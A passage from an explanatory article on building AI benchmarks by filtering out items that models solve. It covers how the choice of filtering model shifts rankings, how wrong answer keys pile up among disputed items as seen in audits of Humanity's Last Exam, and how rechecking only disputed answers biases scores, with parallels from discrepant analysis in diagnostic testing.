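5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining examples, and stop when too few of them reach 0.75 or when the dataset is down to its target size.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered training and test examples together. Phang and colleagues wanted to know how the filter affects a test, so they filtered the two separately and never trained the classifiers on test items. In each round they also applied the 64 classifiers to the test items and removed every item that at least 48 classifiers answered correctly, with no limit on the number removed. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items.

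Here the selecting model supplies the numbers but doesn't vote on any item. Phang and colleagues then scored separate copies of each model that they had trained on the full training data. The own-vote proof therefore doesn't apply, and any loss must come from weaknesses that copies of the same base model share.

Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, test inference between sentences, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Filtering lowered scores on all four, generally by more when a stronger model did the selecting. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent, while guessing would score 33. Scores on the filtered commonsense tests mostly stayed well above the level of guessing.

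The ranking of the 18 models also depended on which one did the filtering. All but the weakest models fell several places when they faced a filter built on their own base, but the ranking still depended on the filter when Phang and colleagues left those cases out. In a 2022 summary, they reported that rankings could also be unstable with TextFooler, a method that makes items harder by altering existing examples.

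They offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A stronger filter leaves more items that no model can answer, so all the models get closer to guessing and their order becomes random. On the inference tests, the models scored between 35 and 45 percent, close enough for a few lucky answers to move a model several places.

Li's results on MMLU support this explanation, since most of the changes in order there were also among models near the guessing level. The commonsense tests fit it less well, because the order varied with the selecting model even though scores stayed far above guessing. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on these tests.

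Chance is a poor explanation for why models fell in the ranking when the filter was built on their own base. If scores were random, the best models would tend to fall because they can't rise, but models in the middle would rise about as often as they fell. Phang and colleagues saw no rises, though 18 models and four datasets gave plenty of opportunities for one. They also found that filtering tended to lower the scores of models with the same base as the filter more than those of other models. So the general reshuffling of the ranking on the inference tests may be largely noise, but the penalty for sharing a base with the filter is probably real.

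Le Bras and colleagues show the effect in points by reporting SNLI scores after filtering with three different models. They also trained the models on filtered data, so their setting is slightly different.

| Model | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (an older system) | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
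| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT and by 5.6 points on the data filtered with RoBERTa. The choice between these two filters therefore changes the lead by 4 points but leaves RoBERTa first, whereas the same two models did change places in the later rounds of ANLI. The 4-point difference may not be due entirely to which of the two models did the filtering, because RoBERTa's lead is even smaller, at 4.2 points, on the data filtered with ESIM, and leads also tend to change with the difficulty of the items.

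### A filter fitted to Claude Haiku

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used a recent model as a filter for a different purpose. The starting set was 11,990 questions published by Ukraine's judicial qualification commission from its examination for appellate judges. Each has four options, and some can be answered from the options alone. For example, one question is which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could discard the wrong one without seeing the question, because its wording is not legal language.

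To remove such items, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the four options without the question. Haiku answered each item eight times, with the options shuffled each time. Random guessing would produce five or more correct answers only 2.7 percent of the time, so Ovcharov rejected the items on which Haiku got at least five right. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such item on average.

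The filter kept 8,128 items. With the questions hidden, Haiku scored 20.4 percent on them, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5 percent on the same items, also with the questions hidden.

Some models' scores on this test are misleading because of a bias toward a certain answer letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92 percent of the kept items, and because A is the correct answer unusually often, this alone raised its score to 29.2 percent. Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter bias alone and subtracted it from the actual score. GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above this baseline and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1 points above, while the other ten outside models were within 1.5 points of it and Haiku was 4.3 points below.

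A further round in November 2026 added five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24.0 points above its baseline, GPT-5.4 was 10.5 points above, and the other three were at most 3.1 points above.

The filter evidently worked for most of the models, including many that took no part in the selection. Staying out of the selection can't by itself explain GPT-5.6's 51.5 percent, because the ten models that scored near their baselines also took no part. More likely, GPT-5.6 recognises correct legal statements that Haiku does not. A filter can remove only the clues that the selecting model picks up, so that model and weaker ones find none in the remaining questions, but a stronger model still does. Haiku's low score on this exam was therefore not evidence that the options no longer gave away the answers.

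Memory is another possible explanation, since the questions and answers had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one of the wrong options and asking models to reproduce it word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 percent, so they had probably seen some of the questions. But when the question was hidden, they answered those items no better than the others. Ovcharov did not run this test on GPT-5.6, so memory remains a possible explanation for that model.

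The table compares the items the filter rejected with those it kept, for the selecting model and four others. The column for kept items with the question hidden uses all 8,128 kept items, and the other columns use a sample of 200 rejected and 400 kept items.

| Model | Question hidden, rejected items | Question hidden, kept items | Question shown, rejected items | Question shown, kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
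| Claude Haiku 4.5 (selecting model) | 80.0% | 20.4% | 80.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 23.7% | 79.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.5% | 23.0% | 74.5% | 47.2% |

With the question hidden, Haiku scores 60 points lower on the kept items than on the rejected ones. The largest gap among the twelve outside models in the first round is 42 points. The outside models also score much lower on the kept items because most of them can guess the items that Haiku guessed.

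Ovcharov found that models that chose the same options as Haiku tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.89. Much of that correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which makes little use of the options, and without it the correlation is 0.58. The models that agreed with Haiku most came from other developers. Mistral's Pixtral Large chose the same option as Haiku on 53 percent of the items, while Sonnet, which is from Anthropic like Haiku, did so on 42 percent. Only one pair of models here shares a developer, but the result suggests that a shared developer is a rough guide to which models will share a loss.

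When the models can see the question, however, as they would in the actual exam, Haiku scores 23 points lower on the kept items than on the rejected ones, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 25 points lower and Gemma 27, although neither took part in the selection. GPT-5.6 scores the same on both. The samples are small, so these figures could be off by several points, but they give no evidence that Haiku's ordinary exam score suffered more than the scores of other models of similar strength. The filter selected items based on answers Haiku gave without seeing the question. As with the two prompt formats of BigCodeBench, a loss on those answers need not carry over in full to answers given under other conditions.

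## Are the selected questions hard, or are their answer keys wrong?

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong, and a filter that selects the questions a model fails will keep both kinds. Questions with wrong keys are especially likely to be kept, because a strong model usually gives the right answer, which is then scored as incorrect.

### How wrong keys pile up

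Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 true-or-false items, and 100 of the answer keys (5 percent) are wrong. The selecting model is right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the errors in the keys. On the 100 items with wrong keys, it answers 90 correctly and so disagrees with the key. On the other 10, it makes the same mistake as the key, so nobody notices the error. On the 1,900 items with correct keys, it makes 190 mistakes. If the builder keeps the items where the model disagrees with the key, the benchmark will have 280 items, and 90 of them (32 percent) will have wrong keys.

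In general, let e be the share of wrong keys in the original set and a the model's accuracy. A dispute arises when the key is wrong and the model is right, which has probability ea, or when the key is right and the model is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − a). The share of disputed items with wrong keys is therefore:

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Accuracy of the selecting model | Disputed items | With wrong keys | Share with wrong keys | Score of a perfect model on the disputed items |
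|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 460 | 80 | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 280 | 90 | 32% | 68% |
| 95% | 190 | 95 | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 136 | 98 | 72% | 28% |

A perfect model would score 95 percent on the original 2,000 items. Its score on the kept set would fall as the selecting model improves, because a better selecting model makes fewer mistakes but its answers still differ from almost all the wrong keys.

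When the model is as accurate as the answer keys, half of the items on which they disagree have wrong keys. When the model is more accurate than the keys, the kept set starts to rank worse models above better ones. On the 136 items chosen by the model that is 98 percent accurate, a perfect model scores 28 percent. A model that is right only 60 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would score about 46 percent, because it more often gives the wrong answers that are marked correct in the keys.

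The formula is for two-way labels. With short written answers, a model's wrong answer will usually differ from a wrong key, so the filter catches those items too. If it catches all 100 wrong keys, their share of the selected questions rises from 32 to 34 percent with the 90 percent model and hardly changes with the 98 percent one.

The assumption of unrelated errors is also too simple, since question writers and models both tend to make more errors on hard items. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 items are hard, with 15 percent wrong keys and a model accuracy of 60 percent, while the other 1,600 have 2.5 percent wrong keys and a model accuracy of 97.5 percent. The overall rates are still 5 and 90 percent, and 30 percent of disputed items have wrong keys, so the result barely changes.

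Repeated filtering makes the problem worse. If a second model with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors filters the 280 disputed items again, 100 remain, and 81 of them have wrong keys. Real models share many mistakes, so the actual share of wrong keys would be lower. But good models rarely give the answer listed in a wrong key, so a benchmark that removes solved items in rounds will tend to keep items with wrong keys until a person checks them.

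### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

The filter for *Humanity's Last Exam* let through about 13,000 questions from over 70,000 attempts. If 5 percent of the attempts, or about 3,500, had wrong answer keys, nearly all of those would have passed the filter, because models would rarely have matched the wrong answer. They would have made up over a quarter of the questions that reached the reviewers. This is a rough illustration, since some attempts may have been new drafts of the same question, but it shows how much the benchmark depended on reviewers to catch wrong keys.

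The exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the review in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers concentrated on whether each question followed the guidelines. The review was not designed to catch every wrong answer key, because many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. After the release, the organisers offered rewards to people who reported errors.

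In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a review of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which make up a little under a fifth of the exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it found that about 29 percent of the answers to these questions were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

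The organisers' own estimates are lower. Before the release, they ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading US universities solved the questions in full. The organisers, the auditors and the question's author then discussed any apparent error until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the types of questions that often caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 percent. With 200 questions, chance could move that figure by about 5 percentage points either way.

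The organisers also report a peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18 percent. Counting every question with at least one dissenting expert raises the figure to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's 29 percent. Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent therefore seems to come from the counting rule. The organisers defend their stricter rule with cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the key and the others did not. Such cases are a good reason not to trust a lone objector. But when the question's author joins the discussion to defend the key, there may be nobody to defend the rival answer.

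The organisers add that some keys are based on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up. Such a key may well be correct, but if other experts can't confirm it, the benchmark's users can't tell it from a mistake.

Two audits of the physics questions show what happens when a strong model selects the questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) took text-only questions with exact answers, removed those that needed only factual recall, and closely reviewed the remaining 99. It found an incorrect or unphysical key on 16. It had not selected the questions by whether a model failed them.

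Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, gave physicists the 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists found a wrong answer key or a flawed question in 86 of them (88 percent). Only 8 of the failures were the model's own errors. The team selected questions in the same way from the other three benchmarks, using a sample of 100 questions from each, and found even fewer model errors.

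| Benchmark | Questions the model always failed | Wrong key or flawed question | Correct answer, graded wrong | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Across the four benchmarks, the model was at fault in 12 of 250 cases. Many of the others were grading errors, in which the key is right but the automatic grader fails to recognise a correct answer. On one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key gives √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit. A filter that keeps every question marked as a failure will keep these questions along with those that have wrong keys.

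After the team excluded the flawed questions, 116 of the exam's 202 physics questions remained. The model had consistently failed 8 of them, which gives an accuracy of about 93 percent. With that accuracy and the other audit's figure of 16 percent wrong keys, the formula predicts that 72 percent of the disputed items have wrong keys. The physicists' figure of 88 percent is higher, but they also counted ambiguous questions and questions with missing assumptions.

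They may also have applied a strict standard. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the team checked every question regardless of how the model had answered, and found 30 that needed repair or removal. So experts can find fault with many physics questions that this model did not select, and selection does not explain all of the 88 percent.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive correction of the exam. The Alibaba team reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the key and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times to provide further evidence. Internal experts then decided which questions to accept, and passed 668 without changes. For questions that were faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and internal experts settled on a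 final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain".

More than 668 questions may have had correct keys, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. In the published results, repairs to the question or the key raised GPT-5.2's score by 38 points on the affected text-only questions and by 10 points on all text-only questions, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had such repairs. Other models' results give similar estimates.

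The "uncertain" questions may also have correct keys. Zhai and colleagues used this label when experts could not settle their disagreement, or when checking an answer required specialist knowledge the team lacked. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought people could check answers objectively.

The audits that did not select questions by a model's failures suggest that between 15 and 30 percent of the keys or questions are faulty or disputed, depending on the subject and the counting rule. To find out how much of this the filter caused, someone would also have to check the submissions that the models answered correctly. The organisers consider their figure of 15.4 percent to be in line with other well-known benchmarks.

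### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Results from many models can often show whether an item is hard or has a wrong key, which one model's failure cannot. Strong models do better than weak ones on a hard item. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to lose the point by answering correctly, while weak models sometimes gain it by giving the wrong answer listed in the key.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, built a method on this difference. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. Suppose this average contains all the information that the answers give about a model's ability, and that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is fixed. Then the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item with difficulty z must follow the Rasch model, a standard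 formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance of passing any given item. Models that pass one item should therefore be at least as likely to pass any other item as models that fail it, and they should have higher total scores on average. An item that shows the opposite pattern may be faulty. The method uses three statistics to find such items. The first is the item's average correlation with the other items, the second compares its links to the other items with what chance would produce, and the third is its correlation with the total score.

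Truong and colleagues tested the three statistics on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Vendrow and colleagues had earlier identified 88 of 997 items in the set as faulty. All three statistics found faulty items faster than two simpler measures, including the variance in the models' results. Each statistic still missed some faulty items, but they did not all miss the same ones.

The team then applied the method to nine benchmarks and asked experts to inspect the items it ranked as most suspicious. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, 42 of the top 50 items (84 percent) were faulty on the benchmark where the method did best, and fewer were faulty on each of the others. This percentage is the method's precision, which shows how much of the experts' time is well spent but not how many faulty items remain among those they didn't inspect.

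The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model review questions before the experts did. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, about 30 of which were faulty, 98 percent of the items it flagged were faulty. However, 93 percent of the faults were grading issues, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". This shows that o1 can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, but the sample had too few wrong answer keys to show how well it finds them.

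The statistics cannot flag an item that every model fails, because the results contain no pattern to analyse. Adversarial selection that requires all the filter's models to fail leaves only such items, so the method becomes useful only when other models start to pass some of them. It can also flag good items if a benchmark tests several skills, because a model that is strong in one may be weak in another. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and use the statistics only to decide which items experts should review.

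### Mislabelled, ambiguous or difficult

A mislabelled item has a clear right answer, but the key gives a different one. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, one question asked where the brain damage was in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. Zhai and colleagues changed the key from the reticular formation to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A mislabelled item can stay in the benchmark once its key is corrected.

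An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. One question in CritPt, another physics benchmark, asked for the energy of a quantum magnet without saying which of two common conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues' experts added the missing definition to the question, because replacing the answer key would not have removed the ambiguity.

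The difficult items that benchmark builders want are clear and have correct keys, but models still get them wrong. One physics question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks for the sum of three numbers that a solver must first derive. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals (1/48, 1/16 and 1/128) instead of the numbers themselves.

A wrong key is sometimes hard to tell apart from an ambiguous question. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and asks what share of the draft is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because small rounding differences in the hardware can make the two runs differ. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The old answer is still defensible if the question is about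 real hardware, so it might have been better to clarify the question.

A model's stated confidence may help to find ambiguous questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question texts, the tested models' average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points. The effect is modest, and a confident model can still be wrong, so stated confidence is at best a reason to recheck a question.

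### When annotators disagree

Benchmark builders often use agreement between human annotators to judge whether an item is sound. This is difficult with adversarial selection. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters keep items with lower annotator agreement, which may mean that the items are ambiguous or that people also find them hard.

Some disagreement is noise. If two annotators each label clear items with two possible answers correctly 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 26 percent of those items. More labels reduce this problem. With 20 annotators, about 17 would choose the right answer on a clear item. On an item with two equally good readings, the split would stay close to even however many people labeled it.

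More labels do not help if the annotators all lack the knowledge a specialist question requires, because most of them may make the same mistake. Giving them more time or better evidence is a more useful test. If one expert produces an old paper and the others change their minds, they disagreed because they lacked knowledge, and the question is difficult but sound. In the organisers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was 7 points lower when a single reviewer's objection was not enough to count as disagreement. Some of those single objections probably came from reviewers who had missed something.

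Disagreement is informative when competent people have had enough time and seen the same evidence but still give different answers. ThaiExam, one of the nine benchmarks in the *Fantastic Bugs* study, draws on Thai school and professional examinations. A native speaker who reviewed it found reasoning questions whose answers depend on cultural norms and that have no single correct answer. A model that loses points on such a question may have reasoned well but applied a different norm from the person who wrote the key. Here the disagreement comes from the question itself, and a majority vote would hide it.

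A builder who discards every item with low agreement will therefore lose difficult items along with ambiguous ones, especially if the annotators are not experts. A builder who keeps them all will include ambiguous questions on which no model can reliably match the answer key. To tell difficult items from ambiguous ones, builders need annotators who can solve the items and who record why they disagree, which costs far more than running a filter.

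## Why can rechecking only the answers a model disputes raise its score?

Wrong answer keys make up a large share of the items a model disputes, so benchmark builders can find them efficiently by rechecking only those items. But nobody then looks for the wrong keys that the model agrees with, so the model keeps the points it gained from them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and 50 of the answer keys are wrong. Models A and B both give the correct answer 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of the errors in the keys. On the 950 items with correct keys, each model gets 855 points. On the 50 items with wrong keys, each model gets no points for its 45 correct answers and 5 points for its 5 wrong answers, which match the keys. Both models therefore score 86.0 percent.

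The builders now use A to look for errors. A disputes 140 keys, of which 95 are correct and 45 are wrong. Experts recheck all 140 without making a mistake and fix the 45. The 5 wrong keys that A agrees with stay in the benchmark, and A scores 855 + 45 + 5 = 905 points, or 90.5 percent. B scores 89.6 percent because it usually answers those 5 items correctly and loses the points when its answers don't match the wrong keys.

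Both scores are now much closer to the true 90 percent. But A leads by 0.9 points, although the models are equally good and were tied before the recheck.

### When the experts side with the model

The experts may also make mistakes, especially if they tend to trust a strong model's answer. Suppose they wrongly side with A on 30 percent of the 95 items where the key was right and A was wrong. They still fix the 45 wrong keys, but they also replace 28 or 29 correct keys with A's wrong answers. A's score rises to about 93.4 percent, and the score of B, which had answered most of those items correctly, falls to 87.3 percent.

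| What the experts do | A, all 1,000 items | B, all 1,000 items | A, 140 disputed items | B, 140 disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original keys) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Recheck A's disputes perfectly | 90.5% | 89.6% | 32.1% | 90.0% |
| Recheck A's disputes, wrongly siding with A on 30% of the 95 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 52.5% | 73.7% |
| Recheck every item perfectly | 90.0% | 90.0% | 32.1% | 90.0% |

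A's lead is now 6.0 points. The choice of items accounts for 0.9 of them, and deference to A accounts for the other 5.1.

In both cases, every key that is still wrong after the recheck agrees with A. Let w be the share of items with such keys, and let a and b be the true accuracies of A and B. A gains a point on each of these items, while B loses a point when it is right and gains one when it is wrong. The measured scores are:

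A: a + w

B: b − (2b − 1) × w

If e is the original share of wrong keys and d is the share of A's disputed errors that the experts accept, then:

w = (1 − a) × [e + d × (1 − e)]

In the example, w is 0.5 percent with perfect experts and 3.35 percent with deferential ones. If the experts accepted only 5 of A's 95 errors, that would raise w by as much as the 5 wrong keys they never checked.

Experts can be much more accurate than in the second case. Vendrow and colleagues compared their revised keys for 100 high school mathematics questions with those in MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that 14 experts had reannotated. The two differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct key with a wrong one. But school mathematics has clear answers, and experts may defer to a model more often on questions they can't easily check.

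The bias also depends on the type of item. When answers are short texts or numbers, fewer wrong keys escape the recheck, because the model rarely makes the same mistake as the key. But experts can still defer to the model, and when they accept its wrong answer, they write that answer into the key. Models that share A's mistakes then score higher too.

If the builders publish the 140 disputed items as a separate hard test, the bias works against A. After a perfect recheck, A scores 32 percent on this test (45 correct) and B scores 90 percent, although the same selection gives A a small undeserved lead on the full benchmark. The full benchmark also includes the 855 items that A and the original keys both got right. The hard test leaves those out but includes nearly all of A's mistakes.

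### The same error in medical testing

Microbiologists had this problem decades ago when they evaluated new tests for infections such as chlamydia. The established method, growing the bacteria in cell culture, rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections. Newer tests detected some of the infections that culture missed, and a simple comparison with culture counted those correct results as false positives.

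Laboratories tried to correct for this with discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace its use to at least 1984 and describe two stages. The laboratory first runs the new test and culture on every sample. It then runs a third test, the resolver, on the samples where the first two disagree, and replaces the culture result wherever the resolver contradicts it. The new test corresponds to the model, culture to the answer key, and the resolver to the experts.

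Laboratories mainly want to know a test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it correctly clears. Hadgu argued in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (*Lancet*, 1996) that the method overestimates both, even if the resolver is perfect. Alonzo and Pepe credit Miller, Hadgu, and Lipman and Astles (*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, 1998) with showing this algebraically and numerically.

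In a simple example, 500 of 10,000 people are infected. The new test detects 450 of them and culture detects 350, their misses are independent, and neither test gives false positives. Both tests detect 315 infected people, the new test alone detects 135, culture alone detects 35, and both miss 15. A perfect resolver confirms all 170 disputed infections, so the laboratory counts 485 infected people and reports a sensitivity of 450/485, or 92.8 percent, when the true figure is 450/500, or 90 percent. The reported figure is too high because the 15 infected people whom both tests missed are never rechecked and count as healthy, just as the 5 wrong keys that A agreed with count as correct.

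Under these assumptions, if s is the true sensitivity of the new test and r that of culture, the reported sensitivity is:

s / [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r)]

The product in the denominator is the share of infected people whom both tests miss. The bias is therefore largest when both tests miss many infections, and it gets worse if they tend to miss the same people. When both tests also give false positives, healthy people whom both wrongly flag count as infected, so they no longer count against the new test's specificity.

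The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example with a larger bias in its guidance for makers of diagnostic tests. A new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of 220 people. A perfect reference test settles the other nine cases, eight of them in favour of the new test. In the revised table, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 infected people, or 97.8 percent. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86.3 percent. The recheck left out six infected people whom both tests had missed and one healthy person whom both had flagged.

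The original comparison gave 90.9 percent, so resolving the disagreements moved the figure further from the true value. The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard.

It also points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because rechecking only the disputed answers can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. In the benchmark example, settling A's 140 disputes by coin flip would raise A's score from 86.0 to 93.0 percent and lower B's to 84.0. So a rise in the model's score after such a recheck is not evidence that the keys have improved.

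Alonzo and Pepe apply the method to real data from 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test, which detects chlamydia antigens, found 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, a sensitivity of 87.0 percent. The two tests disagreed on ten samples. Using PCR, a DNA test, to resolve those disagreements raised the calculated sensitivity to 24 of 26, or 92.3 percent.

PCR results were also available for the 294 samples that were negative on both tests, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe counted anyone who was positive by culture or PCR as infected, regardless of the new test's result. Sensitivity then fell to 24 of 29, or 82.8 percent. Without those two samples, it would have been 88.9 percent. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 instead of two, sensitivity would have been 66.7 percent. A few missed infections in this large group, which nobody normally retests,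 can therefore lower the measured sensitivity considerably.

Discrepant testing is still in use. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, laboratories investigated 62 disputed results, and the reported agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3 percent after they resolved some of them. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles such disputes better because it describes what further tests found but leaves the original performance figures unchanged.

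### When a biased correction is still an improvement

Defenders of discrepant analysis reasonably argued that the uncorrected figure can be even worse. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the two under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. When laboratories retested only the samples that were positive on the new test and negative in culture, the bias in the specificity estimate was small and generally less than with culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture gave no false positives or just a few.

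In the example with 10,000 people, if culture gives no false positives, comparing the new test with culture alone yields the correct sensitivity of 90 percent, and retesting raises the estimate to 92.8 percent. If culture instead wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,500 uninfected people, or 95, the comparison with culture alone gives 315/445, or 70.8 percent. The version of retesting that Green and colleagues studied gives 450/580, or 77.6 percent, which is still too low but closer to 90. If the laboratory also retests the samples that only culture flags, it removes the 95 false positives, and the estimate returns to 92.8 percent.

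Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) likewise conclude in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that either estimate can be closer to the truth. The resolved estimate is never lower than the original, but it is less accurate only if it is too high by more than the original was too low.

For benchmarks, the argument is stronger for a single model's score than for a ranking. In the opening example, the perfect one-sided recheck reduces the error in A's score from 4 points to half a point. Someone who only wants to know how accurate A is should prefer the corrected score.

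The comparison between A and B, however, was fairer before the recheck. If wrong keys on items with two possible answers are unrelated to the models' errors, a model with true accuracy a scores e + a × (1 − 2e) on average, where e is the share of wrong keys. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong, every difference between models shrinks by a tenth, but their order stays the same. Rechecking only A's disputes can reverse that order. Suppose B's true accuracy is 90.5 percent and A's is 90. Before the recheck, B leads with about 86.5 percent to A's 86.0. After a perfect recheck of A's disputes, A leads with 90.5 percent to B's 90.1.

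### One-sided corrections in AI benchmarks

MMLongBench-Doc tests whether a system can answer questions about long PDF documents. Zhang (2026) revised it in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* by auditing questions that one system had answered confidently but got no points for, and changed 106 of the 1,082 annotations. For example, one key gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3 percent, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer was −60.3 percent.

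Zhang documented each change and did not always accept the system's answers. Zhang kept the existing key for roughly 95 counting and listing questions where a capable system disagreed with it but Zhang could not prove it wrong. In another 38 cases, Zhang changed the question, usually because it was ambiguous or faulty. Zhang also reviewed all 208 questions labelled "Not answerable" and changed 14 of their keys to also accept "0" or "none", which can raise a system's score but never lower it.

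Zhang calls the audited questions a "biased slice" and says the benchmark's overall error rate is unknown because no one audited a random sample. Scores are higher on the new version, but that version also replaces strict text matching with a model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. The higher scores therefore don't show how much the corrected answer keys contributed.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues allows a better estimate. Under the original answer keys and grader, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 104 of the 202 physics questions (51 percent) in *Humanity's Last Exam* at least once. The audit raised this share to 93 percent of the 116 questions that remained, but physicists had examined only 12 of those 116.

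Most of that rise is probably genuine, since a model rarely arrives at the same wrong formula as a faulty key. Ambiguous questions are a greater concern. If GPT-5.6-Sol happened to use the key's interpretation, the question was not audited, and another model that used a different defensible interpretation still loses the point.

Corrections can lower a model's score when they are not limited to the answers one model disputes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) uses corrected items from the BIRD benchmark to evaluate agents that turn questions into database queries. Of these agents, CHESS gained the most. In 12 cases, correcting the reference query alone changed CHESS's result from wrong to right, and in 5 of these the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count.

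Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost the most. The corrections changed three of its answers from marked wrong to marked right and ten from marked right to marked wrong. Two of these results changed because the agent had made the same mistake with duplicates as the annotators. If the builders had rechecked only the answers this agent disputed, they could have found the three errors that had lowered its score but none of the ten that had raised it, and its score would have gone up instead of down. The corrections moved agents by as many as nine places in the ranking.

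*RePOPE* (2025) also made corrections in both directions. It re-annotated POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in images. It then changed every label that differed from the new annotation and removed ambiguous items. The models' ranking again changed noticeably.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that the scoring rule can matter as much as the new labels on an image benchmark screened for items that models fail. Under a lenient rule, which accepts either the original label or a corrected one, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. A strict rule accepts only the corrected labels and leaves out images with no suitable label. On the remaining 87 percent of the images, the same model rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, which could be chance.

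The lenient rule lets a model keep the points it gained from wrong labels and adds points for correct answers that the old labels rejected. The strict rule removes the undeserved points. The two results cover slightly different sets of images, so the 7-point difference in gains is not due to the scoring rule alone. The strict result may also understate the change, because the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a separate annotator found.

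### Rechecking a sample of undisputed items

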